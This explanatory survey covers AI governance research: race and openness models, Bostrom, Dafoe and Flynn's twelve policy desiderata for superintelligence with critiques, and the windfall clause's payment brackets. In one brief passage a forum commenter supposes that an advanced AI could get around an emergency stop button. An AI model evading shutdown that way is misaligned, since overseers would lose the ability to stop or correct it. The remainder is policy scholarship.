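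Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If enmity between the two sides is only moderate, the one that is behind holds back until it has caught up. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize it, the model differs from the 2013 one in that a wider gap between the sides reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. This makes it doubtful that a large lead is always safer, which Dafoe had already listed as an open question in his agenda.

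Nobody has measured µ, enmity or decisiveness for AI, so the models can show that a policy such as publishing capabilities might backfire, but not whether it would.

### What developers should share

The race model treats capability as given, but developers can change their rivals' capability by publishing their work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) asked whether they should publish it. He usually used "openness" to mean promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. At the time, large companies such as Google and Facebook regularly published their AI research, and OpenAI had made openness part of its name.

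Bostrom thought openness was mostly good in the short term. Any number of people can use the same code, so releasing it spreads current methods. The effect on new research is harder to predict, because companies may invest less if competitors can copy their results. But they would still have reasons to invest, since copying takes time, which gives the inventor a head start, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He concluded that a laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress, while a rule forcing everyone to be open might not. He expected faster progress to be beneficial in the near term, although he made an exception for things like the code for autonomous weapons.

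He considered two long-term problems. The control problem is how to design AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people or institutions that control such AI to use it for the common good. Openness could make both harder by making the race closer near its end. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest, so more groups will be close to the front.

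If the last part of a safety system takes six months to build and can't be started until the rest of the AI is complete, a leader with a two-year head start has time to build it, but one with a two-week head start must either skip it or let someone else win. The more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises if safety reduces performance. A leader far in front might accept an AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, at least until it finds a better method.

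Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will take all the benefits of AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. People who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness too, as Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI*. Bostrom accepted that wider distribution was attractive but thought openness would also make a singleton less likely, and he feared that the lack of one could be catastrophic. One danger was new weapons. Another involved digital minds, which run on computers and may have interests that matter morally. Bostrom worried that without global coordination, their owners might copy them until each earned only enough to pay for its own electricity and hardware.

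Some people hoped that many AIs of similar ability would keep each other in check. Bostrom replied that the AIs might all contain the same flaw, especially if their developers had shared code. He added that competition between AIs wouldn't necessarily protect people, just as competition among modern humans didn't save the other human species that once shared the planet with them.

Openness might not always favour the weak over the strong. If computing power is the bottleneck, sharing algorithms gives the advantage to whoever can buy the most computers, but if ideas are the bottleneck, it helps small groups. Bostrom illustrates the second case with a simple model in which an AI requires several key ideas. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each idea in the time available, and ten researchers working together have a 65 percent chance. If they need three ideas and everyone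 works in secret, the lone researcher succeeds 0.1 percent of the time and the group 28 percent, so the group is 276 times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are public, the chances are 10 and 65 percent, and the group is only 6.5 times as likely.

Openness has a further advantage for safety, because outsiders can check a developer's work. Developers learn quickly if an AI performs badly, but they may go on believing that it's safe until something goes wrong. Outside experts are less likely to share their illusions. Bostrom therefore judged the various kinds of openness differently:

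| What developers share | Main benefit | Main danger | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Current methods spread and research probably speeds up | Rivals draw level near the end of the race | Good in the near term, risky near the end |
| Safety methods and known risks | Outsiders can find faults and suggest improvements | Some details might also help rivals build AI | Good if these details stay private |
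| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Knowing that a rival is close may intensify the race | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | Rivals may trust the project and fear its success less | None that he identifies | Generally good |

A developer might try to get both benefits by publishing now and becoming secretive later. Bostrom thought this could work, but if a company can withdraw its promise of openness, nobody has a reliable share in the benefits of advanced AI. A firm commitment to share could make the race less intense, since teams that benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut safety. In the race model, this means lowering e. Later work on profit-sharing developed the idea.

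The judgment also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so someone who mainly cares about people alive today has a strong reason to want AI sooner, along with any medical advances it brings. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would accept a long delay for even a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

### If there is no single prize

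Several of these conclusions fail if many companies can build advanced AI and none gains a decisive advantage. A company can still sell its product if it finishes second, so it has less reason to cut safety to be first. In the no-information case with two teams and µ = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.5 to 1. Lawfare gives some reason to expect this sort of market, arguing that AI products have few of the network effects that would let an early leader keep its dominance.

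Bostrom's worry about pausing also becomes weaker without the assumption of superintelligence. A leader that paused for six months would lose sales and perhaps some customers, but not its influence over the whole future. The winner of the race would also be unable to create a singleton, so openness couldn't remove that risk.

But a world without a single prize could still be dangerous. In the 2013 model, only one AI can cause a disaster. If five companies each release an AI with an independent 90 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all five are safe is about 59 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety choices affect the overall risk. Precautions burden only the state that takes them but benefit everyone, so each state has a reason to leave them to others. Bostrom's case for sharing safety methods therefore applies whether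 or not there is a single prize.

### The effects of calling it a race

Teams act on what they believe about their rivals, so a mistaken belief can start a race. During the Second World War, fear of a German atomic bomb helped drive the American project. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that both an AI race and talk of one could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and increase the risk of conflict. They recognized that the language partly reflected real changes, including competition for a small number of talented researchers and China's ambitions to lead the world in AI. They wanted researchers to help respond to these risks and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

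Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes the stronger claim that the story of a race between the United States and China has crowded out useful policy and undermined international cooperation. It traces American fears of losing to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. It's hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the story, because a real rivalry would also hinder cooperation.

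Sarah Kreps argues for faster development of AGI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks the dangers come largely from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another, so shortening that period could make the world more stable. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that this would make accidents less likely, since states in the model tend to be more careful when they are unsure whether extra effort will bring success. But the model doesn't include attacks by one state on another, so it can't show whether a shorter period of uncertainty would prevent a war.

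## Policy desiderata for a transition to superintelligence

The race model and the openness paper dealt mainly with developers' choices. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom and colleagues asked more broadly what governments, companies, investors and charities should want from policy if superintelligence is on its way. They listed twelve policy desiderata, or properties that a policy should have, and derived each one from a way in which a transition to superintelligence would differ from ordinary times.

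### An argument that begins with "if"

The whole analysis depends on the assumption that superintelligence will arrive this century. A footnote cites surveys in which most machine-learning researchers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, but the argument doesn't rely on them. The 2016 version says superintelligence "could plausibly be developed" in the coming decades or century, while the later version calls it a speculative prospect.

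An argument of this kind can be sound even if its assumption is false, but the assumption's probability affects how much anyone should do to prepare. A government that thinks superintelligence is 10 percent likely this century still has reason to make cheap preparations, such as training officials who understand AI, but it would need a much stronger reason to build a worldwide surveillance system.

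The philosopher John Symons, who reviewed the book containing the chapter, thought that parts of the chapter depended on unrealistically optimistic predictions about when such AI would come. In *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Symons (2025) still found it valuable as a "philosophical fable" and compared it to the state of nature, the imagined life without government that early modern philosophers used to work out what governments are for. For example, vast wealth from AI would change what rich countries owe to poor ones, but ordinary economic growth changes this too. Of the twelve desiderata, his reading works better for those about sharing wealth, which countries already have to decide how to do, than for those about voters who can copy themselves, a problem no country has.

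### The vector field method

People disagree about what governments should aim for, so Bostrom and colleagues asked how the special circumstances of a transition to superintelligence would change the policies that people with many different views should favour. They didn't want to defend one moral theory or derive policies from an assumed one.

Suppose a person thinks states should give weight X today to some goal, such as economic equality. In the special circumstances Y, the same person should favour giving it weight f_Y(X), where f is a fairly simple function.

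If one person gives equality a weight of 2 out of 10 and another gives it 8, an f that adds 1 raises their weights to 3 and 9. They disagree as much as before, but both now give equality more weight. Another function might set a minimum, so that anyone who gave equality no weight would give it a little and everyone else's weight would stay the same. The circumstances could also change what people mean by equality, if some kinds of inequality stopped mattering and others became more important.

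The name comes from mathematics, where a vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are moral and political positions, and the arrows show how each should change in response to superintelligence. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn use the idea as a metaphor and don't calculate any arrows. They acknowledge that the method is useful only if the arrows form a pattern. If the change were different for every ideology, f would be only a "lookup table" with a separate entry for each.

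Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also require that a recommendation be universalizable, meaning that people could want everyone to follow it. Suppose superintelligence gave country A a stronger reason to attack country B, and gave B a stronger reason to attack A. Both countries would have more reason to attack, but nobody would benefit from a general policy of attacking each other more, so the condition excludes it. It would also seem to exclude "build superintelligence before your rivals do", even if each country had a good reason to try.

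Twelve desiderata remain, in four groups, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn say there may be others they have missed.

| Group | Special circumstance | Desideratum |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Technology could advance much further and faster than usual | Expeditious progress |
| Efficiency | AI could destroy humanity | AI safety |
| Efficiency | Failures of global coordination could be catastrophic | Conditional stabilization |
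| Efficiency | Change could be too fast for institutions | Non-turbulence |
| Allocation | Everyone would bear the risk, including people who never agreed to it | Universal benefit |
| Allocation | Great wealth would make many goals very cheap | Epsilon-magnanimity |
| Allocation | Wealth and power could shift suddenly, and nobody knows to whom | Continuity |
| Population | Digital minds might suffer unnoticed and in huge numbers | Mind crime prevention |
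| Population | Digital minds could multiply very quickly | Population policy |
| Process | Policymakers would face unfamiliar, deep and technical questions | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding |
| Process | Events could move faster than treaties | Speed and decisiveness |
| Process | Established norms might stop working | Adaptability |

### Efficiency

The efficiency desiderata concern the total benefit from AI, whoever receives it. An outcome is inefficient if another possible outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

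Expeditious progress means eventually developing safe superintelligence and making full use of it, and getting useful products from AI soon. The long-term stakes could be enormous. Bostrom and colleagues cite estimates that spacecraft could reach at least 10¹⁸ stars, with enough resources for something like 10³⁵ human lives. Speed matters more to people alive now, because superintelligence might lead to medicine that stops ageing. But even a purely selfish person might prefer to wait until close to death if they cared little about the distant future, since the transition itself could be dangerous.

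AI safety requires methods that make superintelligence behave as its developers intend and that aren't so slow, expensive or harmful to performance that developers avoid them. It also requires conditions that encourage developers to use these methods. The race model shows why both matter, since a safety method won't help if the leading team thinks using it will lose them the race. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest judging any policy partly by how much good safety work it would produce.

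Non-turbulence means avoiding unnecessary chaos. Governments might rush through bad laws, or pass good ones that soon become obsolete. Countries would find it even harder to respond jointly in time, because international institutions are weaker than national ones.

### Conditional stabilization

The most far-reaching desideratum in this group is conditional stabilization, which calls for drastic measures to be taken in time if nothing else can prevent a catastrophic failure of global coordination.

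Bostrom's other work also discusses two of the possible failures: a cheap weapon that could destroy humanity, and a race in which developers abandon precautions. A slower failure could occur if countries competed for business by lowering standards. A country that protected digital workers from exploitation might lose business to countries that didn't, until no country could afford to protect them.

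Bostrom and colleagues mention three drastic measures: a singleton, intensive global surveillance, and strict suppression of dangerous technology or knowledge. They also recommend milder preparations. Researchers could study how world government might work, and governments could solve more of today's coordination problems to gain practice for larger ones.

The word "conditional" makes the desideratum easier to accept. A world satisfies it by never facing such a catastrophe or by preventing one through ordinary cooperation. Most people would also prefer surveillance to extinction if those were the only choices.

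But someone must have the power to act before anyone knows whether it will be needed, and, like Bostrom's surveillance system, that power could do harm even while unused. If it reduced the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 2 percent but created a more than 8 percent chance of an equally bad tyranny, it would not be worth having. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn don't make this comparison. They also don't say who would decide that an emergency had begun, which matters because a government that would gain control of the world by declaring one would be a poor judge of whether it was real.

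Ben Pace, who summarized the paper for an online forum in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, thought this desideratum deserved much more work. Global surveillance seemed terrible to him on the face of it, and he wondered whether it was premature to jump to that option when there were probably finer distinctions to make. A system that tracked orders for the ingredients of biological weapons, for example, would be much less intrusive than one that recorded everyone's conversations.

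### Universal benefit as compensation for risk

Universal benefit means that everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence, and anyone else it could harm, gets a share of the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would die with everyone else if superintelligence destroyed humanity, so they argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if the transition goes well.

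People usually receive compensation after an accident, but nobody could compensate the girl after humanity's extinction, so she would have to receive all of it in the cases where she survives. If the risk is 1 percent, the benefit in the other 99 percent of cases must be worth at least 1/99 of what she would lose by dying. If the risk is 20 percent, it must be worth at least a quarter of that loss, so a small annual payment would probably be far too little.

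Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn generalize this into a Risk Compensation Principle for other activities that endanger people, especially where the victims couldn't collect damages later. But they warn that an experiment may also produce knowledge that benefits the strangers it puts at risk. Making inventors pay for the risks without rewarding them for the wider benefits might give them worse incentives than doing neither.

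Actors who care little about fairness might also agree to share the gains from superintelligence out of self-interest, because nobody knows for certain who will build it, or where. Such an agreement would work like insurance. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn compare this uncertainty to the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it.

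Suppose ten equally rich countries each have one unit of wealth. AI will give one of them ten more units, and each is equally likely to be that country. If they agree to share, each ends up with two units. If they don't, each has a 10 percent chance of having eleven units and a 90 percent chance of staying at one. Average wealth is two units either way. But if each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a country, sharing is worth one doubling, while the gamble is worth only about a third of a doubling on average. Every country should therefore accept the agreement beforehand, though the country that gains from AI will have less reason to keep it afterwards.

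However, compensation isn't the same as consent. Tony Rost, who writes about how political theory applies to superintelligence, notes that some researchers consider it wrong to build superintelligence without humanity's explicit agreement. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) says they object to it as an impermissible imposition. On this view, the girl would have a legitimate complaint even if the project made her rich. Benefiting everyone could still be necessary for a fair project, but it wouldn't be enough to justify one.

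### Epsilon-magnanimity and a $40,000 income

Epsilon-magnanimity means providing a tiny fraction of the world's resources when that would be enough to achieve something worthwhile and people object only to the cost. It could cover a basic income for everyone, as well as artistic projects or help for wild animals. The name refers to the Greek letter that mathematicians often use for a very small positive number.

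Bostrom and colleagues imagine a world economy so large that 5 percent of its annual output would give every person $40,000 a year. They use a world population of 7.6 billion:

$40,000 × 7.6 billion = $304 trillion a year

$304 trillion / 0.05 = $6,080 trillion, or about $6 quadrillion

World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries. The economy would therefore have to grow to roughly 50 to 75 times that size. At market exchange rates, 5 percent of 2017 output would have given each person only about $530.

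In his notes, Pace gives the share as 0.00001 percent instead of 5 percent. At that share, the economy would have to be nearly 38 million times as large as in 2017 at market exchange rates.

Six doublings make an economy 64 times as large. Over the past century, world output per person doubled about every 35 years, so six doublings would take 210 years. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn cite Robin Hanson's argument that the economy might double every year or even every month after human-level machines arrive, in which case six doublings would take six years or six months. Ordinary growth could eventually make the same income affordable, as Symons's reading would suggest, but probably nobody alive today would receive it.

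This changes which increases in generosity matter most. If an extremely rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1 percent of its income, going from nothing to 0.1 percent would make a huge difference, while going from 1 to 10 percent might matter much less. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn make a similar point about factory farming. A government that cares only slightly about animals may allow it while people are poor, because it makes meat cheaper. If the country becomes rich enough, even that slight concern is enough reason to end it, but a government with no concern for animals never will. In vector field terms, the most important change is to give anyone with no concern for others at least a little.

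Wealth can't satisfy every goal, since two groups that each want sole control of the same holy city will be in conflict however rich they become. The owners of great wealth also may not share any of it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest that an epsilon-magnanimous future could come about if many actors with different values each kept some influence, or if one extremely powerful actor were at least slightly generous. Such a future is therefore possible in both a multipolar world and a singleton, but in a singleton everyone would depend on the generosity of whoever was in charge.

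### Continuity

The continuity desideratum concerns two ways wealth and power could shift. Bostrom and colleagues call the first "concentration", in which the distribution becomes more unequal, with one person owning everything at the extreme. The second is "permutation", in which the people near the top or bottom change. At the extreme, someone's present position has no relation to their future one.

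The paper doesn't claim that wealth and power are likely to become extremely concentrated or to change hands on an extreme scale, only that both are more likely with advanced AI than without it. If machines replaced workers, more income would go to owners of capital, which is already less evenly distributed than wages. The first developer of superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rapid change could ruin some companies and enrich others before investors had time to respond. Automated police and surveillance could also let a government stay in power without support from the public or other elites, and take more of the country's wealth for itself.

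Continuity means keeping these shifts no larger than necessary. It also means keeping institutions stable enough for agreements to last, because universal benefit is attractive as insurance, and that insurance only works if there are still courts or treaties to enforce it.

### Minds that people could copy

"Mind crime" is Bostrom's term for computations that are wrong in themselves, for example because they create a conscious mind and make it suffer. Mind crime prevention means governing AI so that such mistreatment is rare or never happens.

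Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons why people might unintentionally commit mind crimes. Lawmakers have no experience of protecting digital beings and may find the idea silly, as many people once found laws against cruelty to animals. A mind inside a computer may have no face or voice to show distress. It may also be unclear what counts as mistreatment, because something that would hurt a human might not hurt a differently constructed mind. For example, an AI could be as intelligent as a person and have no interest in being free.

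Mistreatment of digital minds could begin before human-level AI. Developers often create large numbers of software agents during training, and nobody knows how sophisticated an agent can become before it might be able to suffer. Copying could make any mistake much worse. If a company ran a thousand copies of a mind at a thousand times normal speed, together they would have more than 2,700 years of experience in a single day.

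An AI system could obey every instruction and harm no human while creating minds that suffer inside its computations. Preventing this is an additional purpose of AI safety, so Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn say that an ideal control method would cover an AI's internal processes as well as its actions.

Population policy concerns how many new minds people create. Many rich countries support children whose parents can't provide for them, which they can afford because human families grow slowly. If anyone could create a million digital children in an afternoon, the system would collapse. Without limits, digital minds might end up with only enough to survive, as Bostrom feared in the openness paper. In the $40,000 calculation, if the economy grew 75-fold but the number of minds entitled to an income did too, each would again receive about $530.

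One possible rule would require anyone who creates a mind to first set aside enough money to support it. Society could relax this rule while the economy was growing, provided that the population grew no faster.

Rapid copying would also be a problem for voting. If a million digital citizens could vote and their number doubled every day, after thirteen days there would be more than eight billion of them, enough to outvote every human. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn see only three options: deny some people an equal vote, limit the creation of new people, or let those willing and able to pay for copies buy elections. They describe a version of unequal voting in which a parent and a new copy share the parent's original vote, so copying adds no voting power. Hanson's proposal to give more votes to minds on faster computers would make it harder to win with many cheap, slow copies, but would favour the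 rich.

### How decisions should be made

The last three desiderata concern how people or institutions make decisions. Whoever governs the transition should be able to reason from first principles, because familiar assumptions may no longer hold. Bostrom and colleagues also ask for wisdom, meaning reliably getting the most important things at least roughly right. This includes admitting a mistake before it's too late. Technical understanding matters too, because a leader who can't follow a technical argument is at a disadvantage when accredited experts disagree.

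The desideratum of speed and decisiveness calls for governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and set up global rules much faster than treaties usually allow. This matters most in a fast takeoff, when ordinary negotiations would finish too late. The desideratum also allows for slowing AI development instead, until ordinary decision-making can keep up.

Adaptability is the ability to revise laws and norms that no longer serve their purpose. For example, people can usually make a deal if both sides agree, but agreement would mean much less if an AI "super-persuader" could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest that a person's consent might then count only if a qualified AI adviser had helped them. They also think courts might have to reconsider life sentences if medicine greatly extended human life.

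Political participation is a more controversial example. People value it because it brings more information into decisions and makes their interests more likely to count. A superintelligence might already have all this information and be able to predict what everyone wanted. Participation could still be valuable in itself, but Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest that people might come to find it quaint, or even perverse, if their involvement only made decisions worse. They present this as a possibility and don't recommend ending participation.

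### Is the method neutral between moral views?

Pace thought the basic idea behind the vector field was that facts matter separately from values, and he found it funny that anyone needed to write this down. A commenter on his notes replied that the method requires a stronger assumption, that facts matter in a shared way. One person may care mainly about what people can consume, and another about dignity and relationships. The first might think a guaranteed income of $40,000 solves most of the problem of losing work, while the second might think the main loss remains.

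Several of the desiderata seem to have very broad appeal. Almost everyone has reason to avoid extinction, and a basic income costing 5 percent of world output is attractive to many people who would reject one costing half of it. Continuity is less neutral. Pace summarized it as a reason for policies that preserve more of the existing distribution of wealth and power, which someone who thinks that distribution deeply unjust may not want. Bostrom and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that if people swapped places at random, those who started out poor would gain on average, but they point out that people who support redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, which swapping a few poor people with a few rich ones wouldn't provide. This is a good reply to the case for swapping places, but it doesn't address a change that would make the world more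 equal by taking power from those who have it now.

The method also gives no way to combine the arrows. Two people could agree that superintelligence makes both speed and safety more important, but disagree about whether to delay it by ten years. One might oppose the delay because she cares mainly about people alive today, while the other might support it because he gives future generations equal weight.

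Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn claim only to be "somewhat neutral" between views and interests that are common among influential actors. This is a sensible limit for a paper meant to persuade people in power. But the girl in Azerbaijan isn't influential, and on this approach she receives a share because more powerful people have reasons to give her one.

The political scientists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal make a related criticism of AI governance research in general. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024) argues that researchers who concentrate on good and bad outcomes may overlook whether the process is legitimate. *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* adds that this approach treats the agenda as already settled and ignores who had influence over it. Erman and Furendal think democratic governance would require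 the people affected by AI to choose its goals together. Three of Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's desiderata do concern process, but they describe how capable decision-makers should be without specifying who should choose them.

### Speed, participation and consent

Public consultation takes time, so a government acting within days will often have to act without it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's desideratum also allows for slowing AI down, which would remove this conflict between speed and consultation if countries could agree on a slower pace early enough. Without such an agreement, slowing every developer in the world would itself require quick and forceful action.

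Legislatures could also decide in advance what an emergency authority may do and when its powers end. People would then have a say before the crisis, even if there was no time to consult them during it. But Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and expand. A temporary authority with a decisive strategic advantage would be especially hard to remove.

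Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination. On this definition, a person isn't free if someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their life, even if that power goes unused. An actor that could stabilize the world by force, and that nobody could stop or challenge, would therefore dominate everyone before any emergency began. Conditional stabilization would be compatible with freedom in Pettit's sense only if the people subject to this power shared effective control over it.

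Rost asks whether people could legitimately let a superintelligence govern them within set limits. He tests the idea against six requirements from political theory and AI safety research, including that citizens can hold the governing agent accountable and shut it down. He finds that it seriously fails four of them. Two of these failures might be fixable through better institutions, but the other two would require new political theory, because citizens couldn't follow the AI's reasons and would always be less capable than it.

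This bears most directly on the passage about participation. Even if a superintelligence made better decisions than voters, that would not give it a right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistaken inference from knowing more to having a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy. Joseph Raz's theory, which Rost discusses, is more favourable to expert rule. It allows an authority to be legitimate if people do better by following its instructions, which they can judge from its record. But they would have to be able to assess that record independently, and a takeoff of a few weeks would leave hardly any record to assess.

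The objection is weaker if humans remain in charge, as the policy paper allows. A quick decision by an elected government that voters can later remove is different from rule by a machine that nobody understands. The twelve desiderata don't distinguish between these cases, because either the government or the machine could be wise, fast and adaptable.

### What a list without proposals can do

Bostrom and colleagues intend the list as criteria for evaluating policies. Suppose one government proposed to control all advanced AI and pay everyone in the world a dividend. The plan would do well on universal benefit and might make conditional stabilization easier, but it would concentrate power. A second plan that left AI to many companies under strict safety rules might spread power more widely but be slower in an emergency. Neither plan mentions digital minds, which the desiderata also cover.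 Policymakers couldn't determine which plan was better from the list alone, since the desiderata have no weights or minimum scores.

Rost considers the paper the closest to his own work but criticizes it for not specifying necessary conditions or classifying the ways a policy could fail. In his framework, failing any of the six requirements makes a proposal inadequate. This gives clearer answers than the desiderata, which by themselves don't rule out any proposal. But he concedes that existing independent institutions, such as central banks and constitutional courts, don't fully meet all six requirements. Applied strictly, his standard might therefore reject almost everything.

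Pace found the paper careful, reasonable and unsurprising, and meant this as praise. He was less sure what it was for, because Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn kept saying the list was incomplete but didn't estimate how much was missing. His best guess was that Bostrom was setting up a policy group headed by Dafoe and wrote down the obvious implications of *Superintelligence* as a starting point. Pace also thought the allocation and process desiderata would apply to any technological revolution, including the industrial one. He concluded that people could make some progress on AI policy without detailed knowledge of the technology.

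Another commenter doubted that law would matter much. The threat of prison would hardly deter developers who expected either an immortal utopia or human extinction within five years, and an inspector might demand an emergency stop button without considering that the AI could get around it. The commenter thought governments could do little more than fund AI research or smash the computers. Technical understanding, one of the twelve desiderata, would help inspectors avoid such mistakes, but the paper doesn't explain how a government could acquire it in time.

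Oxford's case study for the 2021 research assessment, the REF, lists the chapter among the research it claims was influential. It also lists *Superintelligence* and the openness paper, so it's hard to tell how much influence the chapter had by itself.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn leave concrete proposals to further research. They expect each proposal to be designed to suit a particular actor's abilities, resources and political limits. A company could promise to share its profits, as in the later windfall clause proposal, but it couldn't rewrite a constitution or decide whether digital minds may vote.

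## The windfall clause

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argued that everyone should share in the benefits of superintelligence, but they left open who would pay. Under the windfall clause, companies would promise to share any extremely large profits, and they would make that promise before they had any serious prospect of earning them.

### From a moral norm to a contract

The idea comes from chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom proposed that superintelligence should benefit all humanity and serve "widely shared ethical ideals", a rule he called the common good principle. He hoped researchers and organizations would first adopt it voluntarily and governments would later write it into laws and treaties.

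Bostrom thought a company could follow this principle and still make money. Its shareholders might keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and humanity would receive everything above that. The promise would cost almost nothing to make, because any given firm was extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling. He suggested that countries could make a similar promise about their share of the world economy.

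In the Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018), the psychologist Joshua Greene also favours an early commitment. He wants people to agree, before they know who will get advanced AI first, that it is not a private good.

Six GovAI researchers turned Bostrom's paragraph into a detailed proposal. They published a short version (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) and a longer FHI report (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), both titled *The Windfall Clause*. The report added legal analysis and replies to critics. Both versions describe a contract between a firm and a "distributor", an organization that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. OpenAI helped fund the report, and O'Keefe gave an OpenAI address for correspondence, so the work was not fully independent of the industry it concerned. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that they were not very confident that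 firms should, all things considered, adopt the clause.

### What a firm would pay

The payment depends on a firm's annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues treat a profit of at least 1 percent of gross world product as a windfall. They chose a share instead of a fixed sum because an amount that looks enormous today might be ordinary in a much larger economy.

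The illustrative rates for the windfall clause work like income tax brackets, in that each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. In one example, a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, about 1.9 percent of that year's gross world product of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Part of the firm's profit in this bracket | Payment |
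|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1 to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1 to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$5,000 billion** | **$488.12 billion** |

The firm would give away just under 10 percent of its profit. At the same rates, a firm earning 10 percent of gross world product would give 18 percent, and one earning 20 percent would give 34 percent. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06 percent of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm in the second bracket, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that would have reached the third.

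The small payments in the second bracket are meant to let the firm and the distributor practise while little money is at stake. A firm that had already paid for years would also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant the promise to be binding.

Bostrom's version is much harsher above its ceiling. With a ceiling of $1 trillion, the same firm would give away $4 trillion and have no financial reason to earn more, whereas under the FHI brackets it always keeps at least half of each extra dollar.

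The lower rates also raise less. Divided among the 7.6 billion people in Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's income calculation, $488 billion is $64 each a year. They imagined a vastly richer economy, where 5 percent of output would give everyone $40,000. In that economy, one firm's payments would cover that income only if its profit exceeded about 16 percent of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues call their brackets a proof of concept and say the best rates might be very different.

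### Why a firm might sign early

Signing the clause costs a firm little while a windfall is remote. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060, after which it would owe $488 billion every year forever. Using a discount rate of 10 percent, they put the expected cost of the promise at $649 million in 2019. They multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the more usual method divides by 1.1 and gives about $1.08 billion.

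For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences gave $414 million in cash in 2015, more than any other corporate donor that year. Even $1.08 billion is modest for a large company, because it is the clause's total cost over all years.

The expected cost of signing rises quickly with delay. If a firm had a 10 percent chance of earning the same profits in ten years' time, the expected cost would be about $207 billion. A firm that already expected to earn such profits would therefore have much less reason to sign, and O'Keefe and colleagues describe the project as time-sensitive.

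The firm would start to benefit at once. It might find it easier to hire AI researchers, some of whom had protested against their employers' projects at Google and Microsoft. "The Windfall Clause" cites a study which found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. Customers might also think better of the firm if they believed its promise.

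A clause could also protect a firm from governments. A company that made trillions while millions of people lost their jobs would be an obvious target for heavy taxes or nationalization, but countries that expected a share of its profits would have a reason to leave it alone. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, faced a similar danger on a smaller scale. It made so much money from uranium for the atomic bomb that it feared criticism and nationalization, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

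### Whether directors may promise so much

Company directors have a duty to act in the interests of the corporation, so a shareholder might sue them for promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there usually defer to directors' decisions under the business judgment rule, even if the expected benefit is as vague as goodwill.

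Gifts must still be reasonable. Courts use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware case on the point, the parties' estimates of a gift to a museum ranged from 7 to 17 percent of the company's net income, and the court approved the gift without deciding which estimate was right. Under the clause, a firm that earned 2 percent of gross world product would pay slightly more than 10 percent of its profit, and more successful firms would pay well over 10 percent.

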